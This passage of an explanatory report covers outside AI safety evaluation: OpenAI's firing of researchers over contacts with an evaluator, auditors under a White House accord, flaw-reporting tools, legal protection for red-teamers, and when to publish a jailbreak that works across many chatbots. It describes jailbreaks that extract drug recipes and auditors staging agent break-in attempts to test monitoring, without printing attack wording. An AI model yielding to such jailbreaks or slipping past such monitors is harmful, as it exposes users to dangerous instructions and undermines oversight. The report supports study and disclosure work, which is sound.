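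The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and he described that communication as his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the investigation was unprecedented and that the company was still developing its rules as the work went on. They add that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that senior people knew of his contacts with outsiders.

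Wang's case seems to have had little to do with METR. She wrote that OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting. According to the letter, she had asked for the access to end, but the IT department failed to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

Outsiders can't settle which account is right. A company may have good reasons not to publish details about former employees, and the three have an interest in describing their conduct favorably. The two accounts could be partly compatible, since someone could break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. If the rules were unsettled at the time, dismissing people for breaking them would be harder to justify.

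The effect on outside testing depends only partly on who is right. Evaluators learn a lot from employees, who know which records exist and which results look odd. Employees who fear losing their jobs for talking to METR will say less, and METR may not notice what they leave out. The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, which would help whichever account is right.

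The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire for what it calls embedded assessments, so it has not ended the work. Whether it has restricted access is more debatable. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements as a voluntary step but argues that they fall short of that promise.

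One of Apollo's terms bears directly on the October dispute. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company, and perhaps its employees, from rumors and mistakes, but readers may learn only that OpenAI would not confirm something.

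### The White House Accord and its auditors

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks agreed to by the companies that signed the accord. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal. An external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work. An independent committee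 of the company's board oversees this process and receives the reports.

The auditors' main task is to examine the company's controls, not to red-team its models. Suppose a company has software that should raise an alarm when an AI agent tries to break into someone else's computer. An auditor might stage an attempt and check whether the alarm goes off and whether anyone responds. Red-teamers would look for ways to make the agent attempt the break-in. An auditor could hire red-teamers to test the controls, but the companies' commitments don't specify the method.

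The six companies set dates at a meeting with the administration on December 3. By December 31, each is to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board committee meeting by then. The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

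The White House has also changed how it describes the auditor's job. In September, the auditor was to assess whether controls work, which a firm could do once a year from documents and tests. The December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like continuous work on the models themselves. The companies could reasonably choose either interpretation.

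Desai mainly criticizes the Accord for not defining who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. For example, there is reason to doubt a firm's judgment of controls it helped design. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties, explain their methods and state what they left out. The gap she describes is real, though Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and could gain business from stricter qualifications.

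Goodfire's role at OpenAI shows why the definition matters. Goodfire studies how models work internally, and under its November agreement it will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work is legitimate, but a firm that helps debug a model is poorly suited to certify it. OpenAI presents the four November agreements as part of meeting its commitments under the Accord, and nothing in the Accord prevents it from counting all four firms as independent.

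Released systems are covered in principle, because the controls have to operate during deployment as well as training, but it is unclear how much attention auditors will pay to them. OpenAI's first assessments under the November agreements focus on models in training and in use inside the company, where some of the gravest dangers may appear first. They would not detect a jailbreak that works in a public chatbot, and the four commitments do not require the auditor to look at what users have reported. The auditors' findings go to a committee of the company's board. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, but most of the Republican voters polled in May thought Big Tech should not be allowed to do so.

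## How flaws are reported and researchers protected

Someone who finds a flaw outside a bug bounty or red-teaming exercise has to work out where to send it. The developer may have a web form, a feedback button and two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem. If the report goes to the wrong place, the finder may never learn why nobody replied. Because the company has offered no reward and signed no contract, it usually hasn't promised the finder anything, including a reply.

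Pollsters haven't asked the public about this kind of reporting, so the evidence comes from researchers, companies and government offices. Most of it concerns systems already released.

### A standard report and a place to send it

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposes a plan for reporting flaws found by outside researchers. According to a summary by Longpre and Appel, researchers who test AI independently have no legal protection, and no system exists to pass their findings to everyone affected. Many therefore report nothing, or tell only one developer, so the others don't find out.

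The co-authors came from 24 organizations, including Google, Microsoft and several universities. HackerOne and Bugcrowd also took part, and both would probably gain customers if developers followed the paper's advice to set up reporting programs.

The paper proposes a standard flaw report. The finder names the system, gives the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and cites the policy it violates. Tags help the recipient decide what to fix first. Rita's report would include her exact wording, the company's rule against drug instructions, and how many of her tries produced a recipe. That count makes the report much more useful, but to supply it she has to keep asking for drug recipes, which the terms of use probably forbid.

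Longpre and Appel also want each developer to offer a reporting page where people can submit flaws anonymously and still exchange messages with the staff trying to reproduce them, which ordinary email handles badly. Each developer would also publish a policy with a broad scope and rules of engagement for testers. The paper supplies legal wording for these policies. The central promise is that a company will not take legal action unless it has evidence that the researcher broke its rules, so researchers would not have to prove good intentions first.

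A proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would receive reports of flaws that affect many companies and send them to model developers, app makers, hosting services, government agencies and, after a delay, the public. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the delay and handle requests to extend it. The CERT Coordination Center already does some of this work, as it did with the Inception jailbreak, but few AI researchers know about it.

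A center would also hold details of many unrepaired flaws in one place, making it an attractive target for thieves. That is a serious drawback, but the present arrangement also exposes flaws, because people who can't find where to report jailbreaks often post them on social media.

### FLARE-AI

On July 1, 2026, Elaine Zhu, Avijit Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI, a free, open-source tool that puts part of this plan into practice. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared twelve existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations.

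The forms had little in common, and ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Nine of the twelve systems allowed public disclosure, but only three accepted anonymous reports. Recipients said they urgently need to know whether a finder has published the flaw or is about to, but only the CERT Coordination Center and Google asked about this.

| Channel | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports? |
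|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI, content reports | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Flaws and incidents in any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
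| FLARE-AI | Flaws and incidents in any system | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

The entry for Anthropic may be out of date because the company closed its separate disclosure program to new reports in May 2026. Of the four developer channels in the table, only OpenAI's content form is meant for unsafe behavior, so it is the most likely place to report Rita's jailbreak.

The experts disagreed about how long a flaw report form should be. People who find flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to act. Most forms collect only the model's name, but engineers may also need to know how the person was using it. For example, someone may use Claude on Anthropic's website, through another company's coding tool, or in one of several modes.

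FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. Rita would answer no, yes and no for her jailbreak, and the form would then show her only the questions that apply to that kind of flaw. The full form has up to 30 fields, six of them required.

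FLARE-AI asks whether a report involves abuse material because possessing such material can be a crime whatever the reason. A researcher who attached an image to prove that a model can produce it might break the law and put the recipient at legal risk too. If the report does involve such material, FLARE-AI doesn't take it and directs the person to the proper authorities. Of the twelve systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this, although Google sends people to a separate channel for illegal content.

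At the end, the finder downloads the report and chooses who gets it. FLARE-AI suggests developers, coordinators and databases based on the answers, and it keeps no copy unless the finder sends one. The file is machine-readable, so a recipient's software could sort it automatically.

Sending reports is the least finished part of the tool. According to Zhu and colleagues, when the tool came out, it delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produced a list of recipients and a file. Rita could therefore describe her jailbreak once instead of four times, but she might still have to send the report to some of the companies herself.

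Nobody has yet shown that the FLARE-AI form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had found, and their complaints about confusing terms and missing "unknown" options led to changes. These trials provide useful evidence about the form but don't show what recipients will do with the reports.

Easy routing could also worsen the flood of false reports. If each company spends two hours checking a report, one invented flaw sent to twelve companies wastes 24 hours of engineers' time. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the sending feature unless someone controls access to it. They also expect that large companies will connect their systems to the tool more easily than small ones will.

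### What the law and the terms of use forbid

In the United States, the main criminal risk comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. It covers people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their permitted access, and companies can also sue under it. Congress passed a narrow version in 1984 and has expanded it since. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) calls its application to attacks on machine learning systems complex and confusing. Rita has an account and permission to type into the chatbot, but it is much less clear whether an odd request that gets past the safeguards exceeds that permission.

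In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under this law. The policy defines such research as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability". A way to read other users' messages fits that definition, but companies disagree about whether a jailbreak does, so Rita can rely on the policy less. The policy also does not stop a company from suing.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Violators can be sued, and they can be prosecuted if they acted willfully and for private financial gain. A person who looks for flaws to earn money may therefore face more legal risk than a professor who does the same thing.

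Fraud law gets less attention. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) warns that federal fraud law and various identity-theft laws may apply to methods computer scientists use. The Justice Department's policy led many of these scientists to believe that only civil lawsuits remained a danger, but the paper disputes that belief.

The most immediate risk to researchers comes from the companies' terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the leading companies' terms prohibited jailbreaks and other ways of bypassing safeguards, and that a company could close a researcher's account without giving a reason. They knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect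 the researchers, so outsiders can't check how many cases there were or what the companies' side was.

In one public case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who showed that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. The suspensions came without warning or refunds and cost hundreds of dollars. Opening a new account was difficult because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Midjourney warned in its terms at the time that if a user's copyright infringement cost the company money, "we're going to come find You".

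Lawsuits over prompting seem a more remote danger, but when The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Unlike the Times, Rita probably couldn't afford lawyers to answer such a claim.

### The exemption that researchers did not get

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular activities from section 1201. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne, academics and an industry group called the Hacking Policy Council asked for the exemption to cover other harmful output too. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner submitted letters stressing the value of such research.

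Several industry groups objected. The organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs pointed out that manufacturers were adding AI to disc players, so a broad exemption might let people break the protection on films.

In October 2024, the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended denying the requested exemption from copyright law, and the Librarian of Congress denied it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that the researchers' problems came from account rules, limits on the number of requests, and filters, all of which the companies controlled. An exemption would leave those in place.

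That reasoning is hard to fault as far as it goes, since a company could still close Rita's account even if Congress repealed section 1201. But another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), reached a different conclusion from the same record. According to the official notice in the Federal Register (2024), NTIA agreed that most of the activities fell outside section 1201 but thought that certain prompts might fall within it. It also believed the academics who said that the law was discouraging their work. An exemption would have removed one of their reasons to worry, though not the risk of losing an account.

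The refusal did give researchers a statement they can cite if a company threatens them. The Register of Copyrights wrote that the conduct they described does not appear to fall under section 1201, though a court could disagree. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* adds that the law probably still forbids breaking encryption or copy protection for AI research that isn't about security.

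In 2024, the Librarian of Congress renewed a separate exemption for good-faith security research. Someone who studies a data leak may therefore have protection that someone who studies racial bias in the same product lacks.

The Register invited researchers to try again if they could show that section 1201 itself was hindering their work. Petitions for the next round closed on August 24, 2026, and supporters of new exemptions must submit their evidence by December 7, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Office also plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices.

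### What a safe harbor would cover

The 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues has a legal part and a technical part. Under the legal part, a company promises not to sue people who follow its published rules. The company treats their research as authorized under the hacking law, makes no claim under section 1201, and waives any terms of use that would forbid the testing. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that the research was done in good faith.

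The technical part protects researchers' accounts. A company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers, reinstate those it had suspended by mistake, and offer a transparent appeals process. Longpre and colleagues examined seven companies in early 2024 and found evidence of an appeals process at only three. Researchers may need this protection more than the legal kind, because a promise not to sue is little help if they lose access to the model halfway through a study.

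In return, researchers would follow rules much like those of a bug bounty and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

| Risk to the finder | Who can act | Would the proposed safe harbor help? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | The company | Yes, through the technical part |
| Lawsuit for breaking the terms of use | The company | Yes |
| Lawsuit under the hacking law or section 1201 | The company | Yes |
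| Lawsuit by another company or a user | That company or user | Only a little, because the developer can merely vouch for the research |
| Criminal charges | The government | No, though Justice Department policy discourages charges for good-faith security research |
| Possession of illegal material | The government | No |

A company can give up only its own right to sue, so a promise from OpenAI doesn't bind Google. Rita would need four safe harbors to test chatbots from four companies. Protection from prosecution would have to come from the government, and Longpre and colleagues suggest that it may require a statute. A safe harbor also excludes research done in bad faith, such as for extortion, the example given in HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*.

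Researchers' protection depends heavily on who decides what counts as good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this, so a researcher who had just embarrassed either company would have been relying on its goodwill. Under the proposal, the company couldn't decide alone, and a researcher could defend the work in court.

Protection from lawsuits depends on what people did, which answers the objection that criminals would pose as researchers. Someone who sold a jailbreak or used it to hurt others would have broken the conditions and could still be sued.

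Protecting researchers' accounts is harder. A company may receive identical messages from a toxicologist and a would-be poisoner, and its monitoring software has to determine quickly whether to cut them off. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. That could work well for academics, but Rita has no institution to vouch for her, and she found the jailbreak before she could have applied for approval. An appeals process would help her more, provided someone independent reviewed the decisions.

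### What companies and governments have promised

In July 2023, leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to encourage outsiders to find and report problems in their systems. By June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, judged that few of the companies had kept this commitment. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few strongly encouraged safety research or gave researchers concrete protection. All three had themselves proposed a safe harbor for researchers, so they were not neutral. They also reported that several companies had indicated they would change nothing until the government required it.

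Companies' record has improved since then, mostly on rewards. OpenAI and Anthropic now pay for reports of some kinds of unsafe model behavior as well as security flaws. OpenAI also widened its safe harbor to include academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought the limits remained unclear. The 2023 pledge was vague enough that a company could claim to have kept it by opening a narrow bounty.

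Policies still tend to be clearest about security. OpenAI invites people acting in good faith to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws". IBM's policy (2025) protects good-faith testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability". Someone who investigated dangerous medical advice from an IBM model might have trouble showing that the policy applied.

HackerOne (2026) tried to close this gap in January with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that protects researchers only if companies adopt it. According to CyberScoop, the text is meant to cover people who study AI safety and unintended behavior as well as conventional security flaws. HackerOne sells testing programs, so it has a commercial reason to make testing less frightening, but here its interests and the researchers' seem to coincide.

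Government rules cover incidents more than flaws. The European Union's AI Act requires incident reporting for high-risk AI systems, as Longpre and colleagues note in the FLARE-AI paper. Such a duty applies once something has gone wrong, so it doesn't by itself require a company to accept an outsider's report of a jailbreak that hasn't yet hurt anyone. FLARE-AI doesn't prepare reports in the form regulators require.

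The US Congress ordered the Defense Department to develop a bug bounty for the foundational AI models it was integrating into its work. The 2024 law covered only security vulnerabilities, so Klyman and colleagues wanted to extend the program to unsafe behavior.

In California, experts appointed at the governor's request supported safe harbors for outside evaluators and a system for reporting harm after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm, so officials need to learn what happens once people are using a model. The report advised lawmakers but did not itself create any protection.

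### Whether legal fear keeps flaws hidden

The largest survey on this question is about ordinary software. In 2016, a working group convened by NTIA published *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, a survey of 414 people who look for vulnerabilities or stumble on them. When asked what made them hesitate to report a flaw, 60% chose the concern that someone might threaten them with legal action.

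Respondents could tick as many reasons for hesitating as applied, and those who hesitated did not necessarily stay silent. In the same survey, 92% said they usually reported flaws to the maker or through a coordinator, 4% usually published them first, and 4% usually told nobody. At least half of the respondents must therefore have worried about legal threats and still usually reported what they found.

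The 4% is probably too low for finders in general. The organizers recruited through social media, the press and personal contacts, and expected to reach people who already knew about disclosure. People who had left the field years earlier because a lawyer's letter scared them would have been unlikely to answer. About 17% of respondents were accidental finders like Rita, but the published results don't show whether they were more fearful than the professionals.

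For *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 cybersecurity journalists about legal threats between December 2025 and January 2026. About half of each group had received at least one. Among those who said they or their employer had been threatened with legal action, 79% reported an informal threat, such as an email or a call, 69% a legal demand or letter, and 8% a lawsuit.

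Among people who received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work. Up to 37% did, sometimes because an employer refused to fight the threat. One researcher who had received legal demands wrote, "I do not submit anything with my name on it now."

Overall, 44% of respondents said that fear of threats had affected their work, including some who had never been threatened. The question covered threats from criminals as well as legal threats, so fear of legal threats accounts for only part of the figure. Doe and Whittaker recruited volunteers online, and people with experiences to report were probably more likely to respond.

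The evidence for AI is thinner. Longpre and colleagues based their 2024 account on informal discussions among themselves and with people they knew. They reported that some researchers waited to see whether others got into trouble before going ahead. Some studied milder attacks than the ones they considered important, or shared findings only with close contacts. They acknowledged that their sample left out anyone who had been too worried to start.

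The surveys suggest that fear of legal action probably leads researchers to delay, soften or anonymize many reports and to withhold a smaller number entirely. No one knows how many AI flaws have gone unreported for this reason. Better legal protection would also leave other obstacles in place. In the NTIA survey, 95% of those who reported directly to a maker expected to hear when the problem was solved, but only 58% were told. Far more people expected regular communication in return for a report (70%) than money (15%), and companies can provide that communication without new legislation.

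### When to publish a jailbreak that works on many models

The usual argument for keeping a flaw private until the developer has fixed it rests on three premises: a fix is possible, secrecy slows attackers down, and the developer is willing to act. When all three are true, waiting does users little harm and protects them from people who would copy the attack. The premises often hold for a typical software bug reported to one responsive company, but each is less certain for a jailbreak that works on a dozen companies' models.

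A complete fix may not exist, since a filter that blocks Rita's exact wording can miss a slightly different version. Developers who let people download their models also can't repair copies that are already on other people's computers. If Rita agreed to wait until every affected model was fixed, she might wait forever. Partial repairs are still useful, because a filter that stops the simplest version of an attack will stop many of the people who would have copied it.

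Secrecy gives the most protection against attackers with little skill, and there are a lot of them. Klyman and colleagues argue that foreign adversaries will find flaws anyway, and that relying on obscurity "has long been disproven". That argument is persuasive when the attacker is a government with skilled staff, but less so when it is a teenager who wants a drug recipe and would never have thought of Rita's wording.

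The protection also weakens over time. Rita found her jailbreak by accident while translating a novel, so others could find it too. If the chance of someone else finding it were 10% each month, the chance within three months would be about 27% (1 − 0.9³). Each additional company she tells adds people who could leak it.

The weakest premise is that companies are willing to act. Some never answered Fire and Rokach's warnings, and most gave the CERT Coordination Center no statement about Inception. If each of twelve developers independently had an 80% chance of dealing with a flaw within 90 days, the chance that all twelve would do so is about 7% (0.8¹²). A finder who waited for every company would therefore nearly always wait longer than 90 days.

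A publication date puts pressure on slow companies. In the NTIA survey, more than a quarter of the researchers had published a vulnerability after a deadline passed without a response, and another 20% had seriously considered it. But of those who expected a timeline, only 18% thought companies should meet it regardless of the circumstances. Most would probably extend the deadline for a company that explained why it needed more time.

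For a jailbreak shared by many models, the argument therefore supports warning every developer at the same time and delaying publication for a limited period, but not until the last developer acts. What the finder publishes matters as much as when. Rita can tell people that several chatbots give out drug recipes, and name the companies that never answered, without printing the sentence that triggers the recipes. Users then know to be careful, and the companies face public pressure to explain the problem.

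If a researcher leaves the wording of a jailbreak out of her report, other researchers can't check her claim or test whether a repair works. A coordinator could hold the full details and give them to people with a good reason to see them. There is a strong case for never publishing a jailbreak that elicits help with biological weapons, but one that produces only insults could be published in full right away.
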